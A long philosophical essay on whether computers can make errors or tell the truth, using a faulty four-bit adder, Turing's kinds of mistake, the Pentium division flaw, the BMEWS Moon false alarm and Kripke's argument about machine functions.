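# Can a computer make an error or tell the truth?

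## What does it mean to say that a computer cannot err or tell the truth?

Whether a computer can make an error or tell the truth is a question in the philosophy of computing, and the answer depends largely on how literally we take everyday remarks about computers. People say that a calculator got a sum wrong, or that a chatbot told them the truth about a medicine. One argument holds that neither remark can be literally correct. On this view, the calculator made no error because it did exactly what its circuits made it do. The chatbot did not tell the truth, even if every sentence on the screen was true, because it had no intention of telling anybody anything.

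The argument has no standard source. Its parts turn up separately, in the philosophy of mind and in criticism of the AI industry, and a person can accept one part without the rest. Put together, they run like this:

1. Each state of a running program follows from its symbols and its rules alone.
2. So nothing grounds the program's outputs except that process.
3. So every output, even one that comes after a fault, accurately reflects the state of the machine, and no output is an error by the machine.
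4. Telling the truth requires an intention, and a grasp of the difference between fact and fiction.
5. A formal process has neither. So a computer cannot tell the truth.

In step 2, grounding is whatever connects a symbol to the thing it is about. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) traces the puzzle about grounding to the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who asked in 1990 how a machine's symbols could mean anything apart from the interpretation people put on them. In step 3, an error is an output or act that falls short of a standard that applies to it. Steps 1 to 3 support the claim about error, and steps 4 and 5 support the claim about truth. Step 1 also helps support the claim about truth, because picturing the machine as a formal process makes its lack of intentions look obvious.

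### Rehak's statement of the argument

The closest recent statement of this view comes from Rainer Rehak of the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, a critic of how people talk about AI. In *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2025), he argues that AI systems "cannot make truthful claims" because their architecture and data determine everything they output. He also writes that language models, which learn from a large body of text to predict the next piece of text, strictly speaking cannot "make mistakes".

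Rehak bases this claim on how a language model produces an answer. The model calculates a very likely next word after the user's prompt, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text until the response is complete. The result recombines the formal relations between words in the training texts, and Rehak holds that reproducing those relations is precisely what the model is for. An invented court ruling can fit them as well as a real one, so in his view a model that produces one has not failed at any task.

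He does not deny that the ruling is false, and he grants that the statements of AI systems often are. But he argues that the falsehood could not be a lie, or even careless nonsense, because either would require a motive and some model of another mind, and AI systems consist of "complex but purely formal processes". He also speaks of "errors" in chatbot output in the sentence before he says that language models cannot make mistakes. This looks like a slip, but on a charitable reading, an output can contain an error without the model having made one, much as a misprint in a book is not the book's mistake. Step 3 needs the same distinction, which the words "by the machine" mark.

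The full argument goes further than Rehak does. His case does not depend on the idea that a wrong output faithfully reflects the machine's state, or on a grasp of fiction. He has a practical purpose, which is to have complaints about false output go to the organisations that run the systems.

Many people who build or study these systems talk in the opposite way. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) separates dishonesty, where a system asserts something contrary to what it internally "believes", from incompetence, where it fails to form accurate "beliefs". Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, writes in its constitution for them that it wants Claude to hold "high standards of honesty". If Rehak is right, no system is ever dishonest in the Consensus's sense, and Anthropic's hope makes no literal sense. The use of these words doesn't settle whether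 Rehak is right, and the quotation marks around "believes", which are in the original, leave open whether a system can literally believe anything.

### Formal processes and the three levels

A formal process is a series of steps that depends only on the shapes of symbols and on rules for handling them, whatever the symbols mean. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), Harnad credits Alan Turing and others with the idea that computation is such a process and that the shapes of its symbols are arbitrary. For example, the numeral 7 does not look like seven of anything, and a machine can swap it for another numeral without access to the number it represents.

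One objection to step 1 is that a machine must at least understand its own instructions. The philosopher John Haugeland held a similar view. He thought we can make sense of a computer as executing a program only if we take its processor to respond to the program's instructions as meaningful. Step 1 would then fail, because the machine's operation would already involve meaning. Müller (2009), in *Symbol Grounding in Computational Systems*, replies with Wittgenstein's distinction between *following* a rule, which requires understanding it, and merely *acting according to* one. A vending machine drops a can when someone inserts coins and presses a button, and nobody supposes that it understands anything. For Müller, a computer is a longer chain of such processes. His position seems stronger, at least for simple devices, because an engineer can explain everything a small circuit does without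 mentioning what its signals stand for.

The reply rests on the fact that one machine admits of several descriptions. Müller (2011), in *Interaction and Resistance*, gives three:

- On the *physical* level there are objects whose states alter one another's states. In a modern computer these are electronic circuits, but toothed wheels or holes in cards would do.
- On the *syntactic* level we treat those states as tokens of a type (charge as 1, no charge as 0, say) and describe the procedure that turns some tokens into others.
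- On the *symbolic* level we take the tokens to represent something, such as numbers, words or images.

According to Müller, computation happens on the syntactic level "and only there". The same computation can run on different hardware, so the physical details do not matter. The symbolic level may be absent, and where it is present, the people who use the machine supply it. For example, an amount of money on a pocket calculator's display has meaning for the calculator's owner but not for the calculator.

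Step 1 needs two qualifications. First, a state can follow from rules without anyone being able to foresee it. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) described a program he had set up on the Manchester computer. It used only 1,000 units of storage and answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the answer to an untried number. Second, the rules may leave room for chance. ChatGPT can answer the same prompt differently each time, which Rehak attributes to random parameters that its developers included on purpose. Strictly, then, step 1 should read "symbols, rules and any random draw". This randomness is not evidence that the machine has intentions, since dice are random too and have none.

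### A four-bit adder

An adder, the circuit that adds two binary numbers inside a computer, is small enough to follow by hand, unlike a language model. In a four-bit adder, the places are worth 8, 4, 2 and 1, so 0111 stands for 7 and 0101 for 5. The circuit handles one column at a time, starting from the right. In each column, it takes the two bits in that column and any carry from the previous one. If an odd number of these bits are 1, it outputs 1, and otherwise 0. If at least two are 1, it carries a 1 to the next column.

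Now suppose the wire that takes the carry out of the lowest column sticks at 0. This is a malfunction, meaning that a physical part fails to do what its makers built it to do. The table shows how both circuits compute 7 + 5.

| | 8s | 4s | 2s | 1s | Reads as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First number | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Second number | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Carry in, healthy adder | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | |
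| **Output, healthy adder** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Carry in, faulty adder | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| **Output, faulty adder** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 |

The lost carry was worth 2, so the answer is 2 too low. Every column after the first still adds its inputs correctly. The fault changes the answer only when both numbers are odd, as they are in a quarter of the 256 possible pairs. Given 7 + 4, the faulty adder outputs 1011, or 11, as it should.

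On the physical level, the fault is a voltage that stays low. On the syntactic level, 0111 and 0101 yield 1010 instead of the 1100 specified by the design. There is a false sum, "seven plus five is ten", only on the symbolic level, and that level depends on a convention. Under two's complement, the usual way of writing negative numbers in a computer, the leftmost place counts as minus 8. The inputs still read as 7 and 5, but the 1100 that a working adder produces now reads as minus 4. This sum is false even though the circuit has no fault, because 12 does not fit into four bits under that convention.

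A defender of step 3 will say that a circuit with that wire stuck must produce 1010 from those inputs. On this view, the output accurately reflects the machine's condition, and we make the error when we read it as the sum of 7 and 5. Turing had already distinguished mistakes in a machine's functioning from mistakes in its conclusions, and the defender's reply applies more to mistakes in functioning.

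The argument also has a gap here. Step 1 concerns what follows from a program's rules, but the adder's rules give 1100, not 1010. The output 1010 follows from the rules together with a bad wire. To get from step 1 to step 3, the defender must either redescribe the faulty adder as a sound machine for a different rule, under which the lowest column never carries, or let "process" mean the physical process. If she does the latter, the formal character of computing, so prominent in step 1, no longer plays any part in the argument. The numbered argument leaves open which option she takes.

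### True sentences and truthful speakers

The argument that a computer cannot tell the truth relies on a different distinction, between being true and being truthful. A sentence is true if things are as it describes them, while a speaker is truthful if she says what she believes because she believes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives examples of each without the other. If George believes that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction and tells Hillary so, his statement is truthful even if there are no such weapons. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story "The Wall", the prisoner Pablo Ibbieta tries to mislead his interrogators by telling them that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery, though he thinks the man is somewhere else. The comrade happens to be in the cemetery, so Ibbieta's statement is true but untruthful.

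A person can be careful and sincere and still say something false. The British philosopher Bernard Williams divided truthfulness into two virtues, accuracy and sincerity. Accuracy means taking trouble over the evidence before believing something, and sincerity means saying what one believes. A review of his *Truth and Truthfulness* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of someone who shouts a warning about a bear when an enemy in a convincing bear suit approaches. The warning is sincere and as careful as the circumstances allow, but it is false.

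So a computer can produce any number of true outputs even if it cannot tell the truth. On the ordinary reading, the healthy adder's 1100 is a true answer to 7 + 5, and the faulty adder's 1011 is a true answer to 7 + 4. According to steps 4 and 5, though, no truthful speaker gave these answers.

It is easy to accept that an adder can neither err nor tell the truth, but this may be harder to accept for larger systems. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), by the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, discusses the remark that a calculator "says" that 87 × 9 = 783. Their imaginary sceptic, Alfred, dismisses this as loose talk. Cappelen and Dever concede the point for the calculator, because an account of its circuits tells us everything we wanted to understand, but they resist extending it to advanced AI. Those systems behave in complicated ways that a description of their microstructure does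 little to explain, and we may make sense of them by treating their outputs as having content. Cappelen and Dever acknowledge that this does not conclusively prove that any AI performs speech acts. But it suggests that an adder is a much fairer test of the claim that computers cannot err than of the claim that they cannot tell the truth.

The truthfulness at issue in steps 4 and 5 is what AI researchers often call honesty. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls an agent truthful when its answers are true, and honest when its answers match its beliefs. By that definition, a working adder is truthful whenever the sum fits into four bits, if its outputs count as answers at all. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test for language models, likewise measures honesty by comparing a model's statements with its beliefs, and accuracy by comparing its beliefs with the facts.

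### Always faithful, never truthful

The two halves of the argument appear to conflict, since the first is that a computer's output is always a faithful report and the second is that a computer never tells the truth.

The conflict goes away once we ask what the output is taken to be a sign of, and what kind of sign it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts two ways of learning that a room is a women's restroom: seeing women go in and out, and reading "WOMEN" on the door. The women going in and out are a natural sign, which indicates a fact because it depends on that fact, whether or not anyone intends it as a message. The word on the door is a conventional sign, the kind people use to make statements. The first half of the argument treats 1010 as a natural sign of what happened in the circuit, while the second half concerns whether 1010 could be a truthful statement about 7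 and 5. One can consistently accept that it is such a sign and deny that it could be such a statement. Rehak's concession that outputs can be false treats them as conventional signs, since a natural sign, such as women walking through a door, cannot be false.

The two halves therefore need separate tests, because refuting one does not automatically refute the other. If 1010 is an error by the adder after all, the adder still has no intentions, so steps 4 and 5 still stand. But if some machine can be truthful, it must be able to take things to be true, and anything that can do that can presumably take a falsehood to be true, which is one way of being in error. A truthful machine would therefore be a counterexample to both halves. The claim about error is easier to refute, and an attempt can start with an adder that has one bad wire.

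## When a computer gives a wrong answer, what has gone wrong?

The adder with the stuck wire gives 10 for 7 + 5, so something is clearly wrong. People who hold that computers cannot err place the fault in the wire, the design, or the person reading the display, rather than in the computation. That may be right for only some wrong answers, so it helps to distinguish the kinds.

### Turing's two kinds of mistake

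In 1950, Turing listed things that people said a machine could never do, including making mistakes, falling in love and enjoying strawberries and cream. He found the claim about mistakes curious, and was tempted to ask whether machines were any the worse for not making them. But he also suggested that the critics might have had in mind his imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with hidden players and has to tell a machine from a human being. On that reading, the interrogator could identify the machine because it got every sum right. Turing replied that a machine programmed for the game would give wrong answers on purpose.

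Turing's paper contains a wrong sum that may be an example, though he doesn't comment on it. The interrogator asks a player to add 34957 and 70764. After about thirty seconds the player answers 105621, but the right answer is 105721. Anyone who adds in columns and forgets to carry from the tens to the hundreds will get the player's answer. The adder with the stuck wire loses a carry in much the same way.

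Turing distinguished two kinds of error. An *error of functioning* comes from a mechanical or electrical fault that makes a machine behave differently from how its designers intended. An *error of conclusion* occurs when a machine outputs something false. A machine that gives a wrong answer to fool an interrogator makes an error of conclusion but not one of functioning. Turing suspected that people who say machines cannot make mistakes confuse the two.

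Turing observed that philosophers like to ignore errors of functioning, and so end up discussing *abstract machines*. In one of his examples, a wheel clicks round a third of a turn every second unless someone stops it with a lever, and a lamp lights in one of its three positions. A table describes the device by giving the next position for each present position and lever setting. The abstract machine is whatever the table describes. A real wheel can jam and no longer match the table, but the abstract wheel always matches it, so it is by definition incapable of errors of functioning. Turing granted that in this sense machines can never make mistakes. This is the only sense in which step 3 of the argument follows directly from step 1, and it doesn't apply to a physical object such as an adder on a workbench.

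Errors of conclusion arise only when somebody attaches a meaning to a machine's output, for example by having it type equations or English sentences. If the machine types a false one, it has made an error of conclusion, and Turing saw no reason to think a machine couldn't do that. A machine with every circuit working properly might just type "0 = 1" over and over. His more serious example is a machine that draws general conclusions from particular cases, as scientists do. Any such method will sometimes lead to a false conclusion, however well the machine carries it out. A language model seems to be this kind of machine.

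This refutes the unqualified claim that machines cannot make mistakes. It is less effective against step 3, which says that no output is an error *by the machine*. A defender of step 3 can agree that "0 = 1" is false and add that people, not the machine, made it a sentence about numbers. Turing gives no argument against this. Moreover, an error of conclusion as he defines it need not be a failure, because a false output is an error only if some standard requires a true one. A machine that types 105621 in order to mislead has typed something false but has done exactly what its programmer wanted.

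### The Pentium division flaw

A design fault, meaning a flaw in a program, circuit or specification that works exactly as somebody made it, also has no obvious place under Turing's two headings. Intel's Pentium processor had a famous design fault, which came to light in 1994, that made it divide certain numbers wrongly. The chip worked out a quotient one digit at a time, as people do in long division, and looked up each digit in a table built into the circuit. A few entries that should have held a 2 held a 0 instead.

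Ordinary decimal division shows why one bad table entry matters. The quotient of 1 ÷ 7 begins 0.14, and the next digit should be 2. Suppose the table gives 0 instead. The remainder is now too large for the later digits to use up. Even if they are all 9s, the quotient reaches only 0.140999…, or 0.141, when it should be 0.142857…. The Pentium worked in base 4 with a more elaborate table, but a single bad lookup still spoiled the rest of the answer.

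The best-known example is 4195835 ÷ 3145727. Multiplying the quotient by 3145727 ought to give back the number we started with.

| | Quotient | Quotient × 3145727 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.33382045 | 4195835 |
| Flawed Pentium | 1.33373907 | 4195579 |

The quotient is wrong from the fourth decimal place on, and multiplying it by the divisor gives a number 256 too small. No part of the chip had broken. Every Pentium with the same design gave this answer every time, so swapping one for another changed nothing.

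So there was no error of functioning, if that requires a mechanical or electrical fault, because each chip matched the circuit that Intel had laid out. But Intel had also designed the chip to divide, and it did not do that reliably. The Pentium worked "as designed" if the phrase refers to the drawing, but not if it refers to the purpose.

Calling the answer an error of conclusion is not quite enough either. A working processor can store only so many digits, so it rounds. If we read its output as the exact quotient, that output is also false. Nobody calls this an error, because the rules for such arithmetic allow rounding in the last digit but not a discrepancy in the fourth decimal place. We need a specification to explain why one inexact answer is right and the other wrong, and Turing's distinction does not include one.

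### Faults at four levels

A computing system miscomputes when it fails to compute what it is supposed to compute. Engineers build these systems in stages, and each stage can go wrong by itself. In *Miscomputation*, Fresco and Primiero (2013) use this fact to classify miscomputations, analysing how people design and implement computing systems at various levels of abstraction. They conclude that malfunction, as philosophers usually understand it when discussing artefacts, is only one type of miscomputation.

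Four levels are enough for the adder. A *specification* states what the system should produce. An *algorithm* is a method for producing it, a *program* is that method written as instructions, and the *hardware* carries them out. The table gives one failure at each level. For the program failure, we assume that a few lines of software, rather than a fixed circuit, add the numbers column by column.

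| Level | Fault | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Calls for a four-bit result, though the users need sums above 15 | 9 + 8 | 0001, or 1 |
| Algorithm | Sends on a carry only if both of the column's own bits are 1 | 7 + 5 | 1000, or 8 |
| Program | Stops after three columns | 7 + 5 | 0100, or 4 |
| Hardware | Lowest carry wire sticks at 0 | 7 + 5 | 1010, or 10 |

The bad algorithm goes wrong in the 2s column. That column has a 1, a 0 and an incoming carry, so there should be a carry to the 4s column. But the algorithm computes the outgoing carry from only the 1 and the 0, so it carries nothing and its answer is 4 too low.

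In each case something fails to match the level above it. The wire doesn't match the circuit its makers designed, the program doesn't match the algorithm, and the algorithm doesn't do what the specification requires. The specification doesn't match what people wanted from an adder, which they never wrote down. The Pentium flaw is closest to the program row, because the division method was sound but Intel implemented it incorrectly in silicon.

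We also detect these faults in different ways. Primiero's *A Taxonomy of Errors for Information Systems* uses a related scheme, which separates mistakes in conceiving a task from failures in choosing rules or data and from slips in carrying out a suitable procedure. Slips are the easiest to fix, because the correct procedure is already available. Rerunning the procedure does not expose a mistake, because the fault is in how somebody defined the task. With the adder, we can find the stuck wire by trying the same sum on a second adder. If the specification was at fault, the second adder will give the same answer as the first.

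The taxonomy is useful to engineers, but it gives only limited support to the claim that the adder *itself* erred. In the first three rows, the hardware followed its instructions, which a person had got wrong. Only the last row could describe an error by the machine.

### Does a machine ever miscompute?

The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini would count all four rows. Dewhurst (2020) explains his view in *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation* before rejecting it. On Piccinini's account, a physical computer is a mechanism whose function is to transform digits according to a rule. A mechanism can fail to perform its function, so a system miscomputes when it "fails to follow every step of the procedure it's supposed to follow" up to the correct output. For Piccinini, a theory of computation must allow for miscomputation, because miscomputation matters a great deal in computer science.

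He lists five ways a system can miscompute. It can miscompute relative to what its designer intended, to the blueprint, or to what the manufacturer actually built, and it can also miscompute through bad programming or incorrect use. If he is right, step 3 is plainly false. But his list is very broad. If someone wants the product of 7 and 5 and presses the plus key, the result is a miscomputation on his account, though it would be odd to blame the calculator.

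The list also implies that two adders in the same condition can miscompute in different ways. Suppose that the factory forgot to connect one adder's lowest carry wire, and that the same wire came loose in another adder after a year in service. The two circuits now give the same answers to every sum, but the first miscomputes relative to its blueprint and the second relative to what the factory built. Only their histories differ, so nobody could tell which kind of miscomputation had occurred by studying the computation. This doesn't refute Piccinini, since plenty of ordinary properties depend on history, such as being a forged banknote.

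Dewhurst argues that none of the five is miscomputation, strictly speaking. There are hardware problems and errors by the people who design, make, program and use computers, but no further kind of failure that is distinctively computational.

In his view, a computer given a bad program runs it as written, and the mistake belongs to whoever wrote it. According to Dewhurst, Fresco and Primiero take a similar view despite their broad taxonomy, holding that a computing system itself can make only errors of functioning, though they include some software faults among these.

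Malfunctions are harder for him, and he reports that in 2014 he still thought they could be miscomputations. He now divides them into two groups. Some, such as a fire, stop the machine from computing at all, so it isn't computing wrongly. Others leave the machine running but change what it does, as in his example of a single logic gate. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, while an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one of them is. Suppose an input of 1 is one volt, an input of 0 is no volts, and the gate outputs 1 when its inputs add up to more than 1.5 volts. This makes it an AND gate, but if the threshold drifts down to half a volt, the same component becomes an OR gate.

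In the adder, an AND gate can produce the carry out of the lowest column. If that gate drifts into an OR gate, 4 + 1 comes out as 0111, or 7. Because the adder keeps only four bits, the answer is 2 too high, modulo 16, whenever exactly one of the two numbers is odd, which is half of all possible pairs. Dewhurst denies that the gate is computing the wrong thing, though this looks like a clear case of it. He says that to compute is just to follow a rule, and that a machine follows the rule embodied in its physical structure, with no access to the rule its designer had in mind. The drifted gate responds to its inputs exactly as its new structure dictates, so it correctly computes OR.

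If he is right, step 3 has the redescription of the faulty adder that it needed.

But Dewhurst's claim is weaker than step 3. He accepts that the drifted gate is a malfunctioning component, and he has no objection to the word "miscomputation" in informal talk. Someone could agree with his whole paper and still say that the adder is faulty and its answer wrong, though not that it *computed* wrongly. The philosopher Chris Tucker defines miscomputation as a mismatch between what a system should do and what it actually does. Dewhurst grants that such mismatches explain what people usually call miscomputation, but he would reserve "computation" for what the system actually does, so much of the dispute is about how to use that word.

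Dewhurst's position has two weaknesses where the dispute is about more than a word. One is that his notion of computing correctly excludes very little. If we read a machine's rule off its present structure, then any machine that computes at all computes correctly, whatever state it is in, so saying that an adder computed correctly adds nothing to saying that it computed.

The other weakness concerns faults that come and go. In June 1980, computers at NORAD, the joint air defence command of the United States and Canada, sent out false reports of a Soviet attack. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) explains that NORAD's routine messages gave the number of missiles launched as 000, but some of the zeros came out as 2s, so the messages showed first 2 missiles and then 200. The Pentagon blamed a failed 46-cent chip and faulty message design. But Defense Secretary Harold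 Brown told President Carter that NORAD could not make the suspected circuit fail again in tests.

A permanently stuck wire arguably gives an adder a new rule, but a chip that fails for a moment and then passes its tests has no lasting new structure that could embody a new rule. Dewhurst could coherently say that the computer briefly stopped computing or briefly followed some other rule. But it is more natural to say that the machine had one rule throughout and, for a moment, failed to carry it out.

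Dewhurst acknowledges that his argument assumes computing is a matter of structure alone, much as Müller holds that computation happens only on the syntactic level. On a rival view, computing means manipulating representations, which are states that stand for something. Dewhurst concedes that on this view some misrepresentations, states that represent the world incorrectly, might plausibly count as miscomputations. He thinks the rival view is mistaken, but the computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith held a version of it. Smith's favourite example was a false alarm in which no chip had failed.

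### The Moon over Greenland

The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, or BMEWS, was a chain of radars that the United States built to detect Soviet missiles coming over the Arctic. Its first site, at Thule in Greenland, entered initial service on 1 October 1960. Four days later, the Moon caused it to raise a false alarm at NORAD.

Some accounts exaggerate the incident. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, writes that the radar indicated a massive attack "with a certainty of 99.9 percent". Time's *Reaching for the Moon* describes a "frantic flap" spreading over the continent while bombers stood ready on the runways. Ray's declassified Air Force history, *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, is more sober and much closer to the records, and it gives no percentage and mentions no bombers. It confirms that the rising Moon set off alarm level five, the highest at the time. The radar swept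 two fan-shaped zones of sky, one above the other, and reported something entering the lower zone and, twenty minutes later, the upper one. The system was also built to predict where missiles would land, but it made no such predictions, so NORAD's staff treated the alarm as false.

The radar had detected a real object. Its search sets had an estimated range of 2,500 nautical miles, and an echo from that distance returns in about 0.03 seconds. The Moon is about 240,000 miles away, and its echo took 2.6 seconds. A radar that times each echo from its most recent pulse will mistake such a late echo for one from a nearby object, which is presumably why, as Time reports, the echoes looked just like those of much nearer missiles. DDRE (1961), a Pentagon assessment of missile defence, makes the designers' oversight easier to understand. It noted that a radar echo from the Moon had seemed remarkable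 only a few years earlier. By 1961 transmitters were so powerful that such echoes had become numerous and strong.

According to Ray, the Air Force's requirement of November 1957 called for a system that would reject false alarms caused by meteors and atmospheric phenomena, a description that doesn't cover the Moon. But in the same document the Air Force also wanted the network to aspire to 100 per cent reliability, and a missile warning system that reports the Moon seems to have failed by that standard. The claim that BMEWS met its specification is therefore easier to defend for the detailed instructions its computers ran than for the broad requirement the Air Force started with.

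### Correct relative to a model

McCarty (2024), in *the infallible computer*, attributes the alarm to a computer error in NORAD's software. Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, uses the same incident to argue that the program did not fail, at least in its own terms. He was addressing a symposium on unintentional nuclear war, when computer scientists were developing mathematical proofs that programs were correct. He concluded that there was no reason to think such a proof would have prevented the alarm.

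Smith's argument starts from how people write programs. A designer first forms a model of the part of the world the program will deal with. A model of traffic may include how long a car takes to cross a junction and how much metal the car contains. It has to leave out nearly everything else, because a model that included everything would be useless. The program then works in terms of the model. Bicycles have trouble at some traffic lights, for example, because they contain too little iron to trigger the metal detectors under the road. The lights work as designed, but the model behind the design doesn't account for bicycles.

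Two relationships have to be right, one between the program and the model, and another between the model and the world. A proof of correctness concerns only the first. It shows that any system that obeys the program will satisfy the specification, and the program and specification are both formal descriptions written in terms of the same model. Smith thought it misleading to call this correctness and proposed *relative consistency* instead.

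He gives the example of a factoring program. The specification requires that, given a number C, the program produce numbers A and B such that A × B = C. Someone writes a program, proves that it meets the specification, and tries it on 14, expecting 2 and 7. It returns 1 and 14. The proof was sound, since 1 × 14 = 14, but the specification did not express what its author wanted. She adds that neither A nor B may be 1. The next version returns −1 and −14, which meets the new specification but is just as useless. Treating the specification as the authority whenever it and the program disagree doesn't help, because specifications tend to be long and complicated and have bugs of their own. In practice, people usually adjust both until they match.

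In the Moon incident, the failure was in the other relationship, between the model and the world. The model behind BMEWS was too simple because it did not allow for an echo from so far away. A proof that the program met its specification would not have revealed this flaw, and neither would a simulated attack, since a simulation is also built from a model. Smith warned that "there will always be another moon-rise", and the early history of BMEWS supports his warning. Ray records that after engineers had stopped the Moon's echoes from reaching the computer, false reports came from vehicles driving near the radar reflectors, and then from satellites and their fragments. The engineers fixed each problem once they knew about it.

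This undermines the most natural defence of step 3, that a machine which follows its instructions has done nothing wrong. The defence works if we judge the machine only by whether it follows its program. But the Air Force bought BMEWS to find out whether missiles were coming, and by that standard the alarm was wrong even if every component and line of code was in order. Smith also points out that we do not accept this defence from people. A soldier who commits an atrocity by following orders to the letter can face a court martial, because we expect people to notice when their instructions no longer fit the situation.

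The machine did not necessarily make the error. Smith thought that the computers of his day were nowhere near being responsible for anything, and one can blame the designers for the model without blaming the radar for using it. But he also held that computers act on representations of the world ("no computation without representation", as he put it). If he was right, the alarm was a misrepresentation, because the system represented an attack when there was none. If computing involves no representation, as Dewhurst and Müller think, there was only a pattern of signals, which NORAD's staff read as a warning.

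Smith's account also makes it harder to say what a correct output would be. He imagines a chain of people. The public wants peace, and the President thinks that requires a strong defence. The Defense Department thinks a strong defence requires nuclear weapons, and the weapons' designers ask for systems to monitor radar signals. At the end of the chain, a technician writes a program that responds to the difference between two volts and four volts on a particular wire. If being correct means doing what was intended, Smith asks, whose intention does the program have to satisfy? It might do everything the technician intended and still bring about the war the public most wanted to avoid.

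## Who or what sets the standard by which an output counts as wrong?

Smith asked whose intention a program has to satisfy, and the same question arises for a single circuit. With its lowest carry wire stuck at 0, the adder gives 10 for 7 + 5. We call this wrong because we assume that the circuit is supposed to add. But for sums up to 15, the circuit always outputs a + b when at least one of the numbers is even, and a + b − 2 when both are odd. If it were supposed to compute this function, which we can call *oddition*, all of these outputs would be correct, including 10 for 7 and 5.

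Somebody could want oddition, even though it sounds like a philosopher's invention. Suppose a museum room has two doors, each with a visitor counter and a light switch. Each door sends four bits. The first three give the number of visitors who have come in, and the last is 1 if the switch is up. The light is on when exactly one switch is up, as on many staircases. The museum wants a circuit that adds up the visitors and reports whether the light is on. If the last column could carry, two raised switches would count as an extra visitor, so the circuit must block that carry. Processor designers block carries in much the same way when they want one circuit to add several short numbers stored side by side.

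| Lowest carry wire | Output for 0111 and 0101 | Read as a sum | Read by the museum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 1100 | 12, correct | 6 visitors, light off; one visitor too many |
| Stuck at 0 | 1010 | 10, which is 2 too low | 5 visitors, light off; correct |

Whether a wire's condition counts as a fault depends on the building it belongs in, because another building may require that same condition. Nothing inside the circuit determines which building the wire belongs in.

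### Kripke's argument about machines

The philosopher Saul Kripke developed a general argument of this kind against functionalism, the view that mental states are like the states of a program, which a brain or other hardware could run. He published only a long footnote on it, in a 1982 book on Wittgenstein, but gave a fuller version in lectures in 1984. *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess 2016) and *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules* (Buechner 2011) reconstruct the argument from the lectures. Buechner notes in *Does Kripke's Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View* (2018) that his earlier account separates Kripke's points from his own only in direct quotations, so some of the details may be Buechner's.

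The argument starts from the fact that a physical machine has limited storage and eventually wears out, so a machine that multiplies can't give the right product for every pair of numbers. Burgess compares multiplication with "nultiplication", which gives the same answers for numbers below some limit too large for any machine to reach, and 0 for everything else. Whatever the machine does in its working life will fit both functions, which raises the question of what makes it a multiplier.

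A natural answer is that the machine would always give the right product if it had enough storage and nothing went wrong. Kripke's reply, which Burgess regards as the crucial point of the whole discussion, is that a machine malfunctions when it doesn't do what it is supposed to do, and physics doesn't describe what things are supposed to do. Physical facts may settle whether a machine is malfunctioning *as a multiplier* or *as a nultiplier*, but not which of these to treat it as. Buechner describes the resulting circle. To find out which function a machine computes, we have to idealise its behaviour by ignoring its breakdowns. But we can't tell which events are breakdowns until we know which function it computes.

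The adder shows that the circle does not depend on enormous numbers. The circuit accepts only 256 pairs, so an engineer could test them all. Her results would show that the damaged circuit computes oddition, but not whether it is a sound device for oddition or a broken adder.

Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, replied that a minor elaboration of the standard account of computing a function avoids the circle. Stabler's example is a conductor that passes on as many voltage pulses as it receives. He takes it to compute the identity function, which returns every number unchanged, so long as it is operating normally. Ramos-Díaz (2026), in *A New Problem for Naturalizing Logico-Mathematical Knowledge?*, supposes that the device gives no output when it receives more than ten pulses. We might call it an identity device that fails above ten. But people on another planet might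 use a function that returns numbers up to ten unchanged and gives 0 for larger ones, and they could call the same device, physically unchanged, an excellent device for that function.

Stabler's reply may explain what a device *does* compute. An engineer can list normal conditions in physical terms, such as a temperature range and a supply voltage, without mentioning addition. Under those conditions the damaged adder computes oddition. To conclude that it *should* add, she has to include "carry wire connected" in the list, and the museum's engineer would leave that out.

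This helps step 3 less than it might seem to. Dewhurst said that the drifted gate *correctly* computes OR, but if a circuit's structure can't make an output wrong, it can't make one right either. To reach step 3 from Kripke's argument, we would have to add that nothing outside a machine can set a standard for it, which Kripke did not believe. According to Burgess, he observed that we rarely notice the problem because people designed our computers to do particular things.

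### Designers, users and history

The designers wanted the adder to add, so if their intentions set the standard, the stuck wire is a fault and 10 is the wrong answer, as expected. This standard works less well when a machine changes hands. If the museum buys a batch of damaged adders because they suit its doors, it seems perverse to call its accurate visitor counts errors.

A language model has designers too, but they didn't write its instructions line by line. They wrote a training procedure that adjusted a huge set of numbers, called weights, to improve the model's outputs. No blueprint specifies what any particular weight should be, so nobody can find a faulty weight, as they could a stuck wire, by comparing the model with its design. But the designers did have purposes for the system as a whole. Rehak himself observes that manufacturers and operators correct AI systems that don't fulfil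 their purposes, and he takes this to show that the systems are tools. But a tool that doesn't fulfil its purpose falls short of a standard, so an invented court ruling seems to count as an error in a system that a company built for legal research.

The way people use a machine explains the museum's second-hand adders better. Buechner asks which users get to stipulate what a computer computes, and what competence they need, but leaves these questions open. One person's wishes surely can't set the standard, because then a calculator would be faulty whenever its user pressed the wrong key. A shared practice could set it more plausibly, since people who use adders for sums compare the results and replace adders whose results don't match. With a language model, the practice can vary from one request to the next. A lawyer who asks for precedents needs real ones, while a novelist may want an invented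 ruling for a courtroom scene. The same sentence would then be an error in the lawyer's conversation but not in the novelist's.

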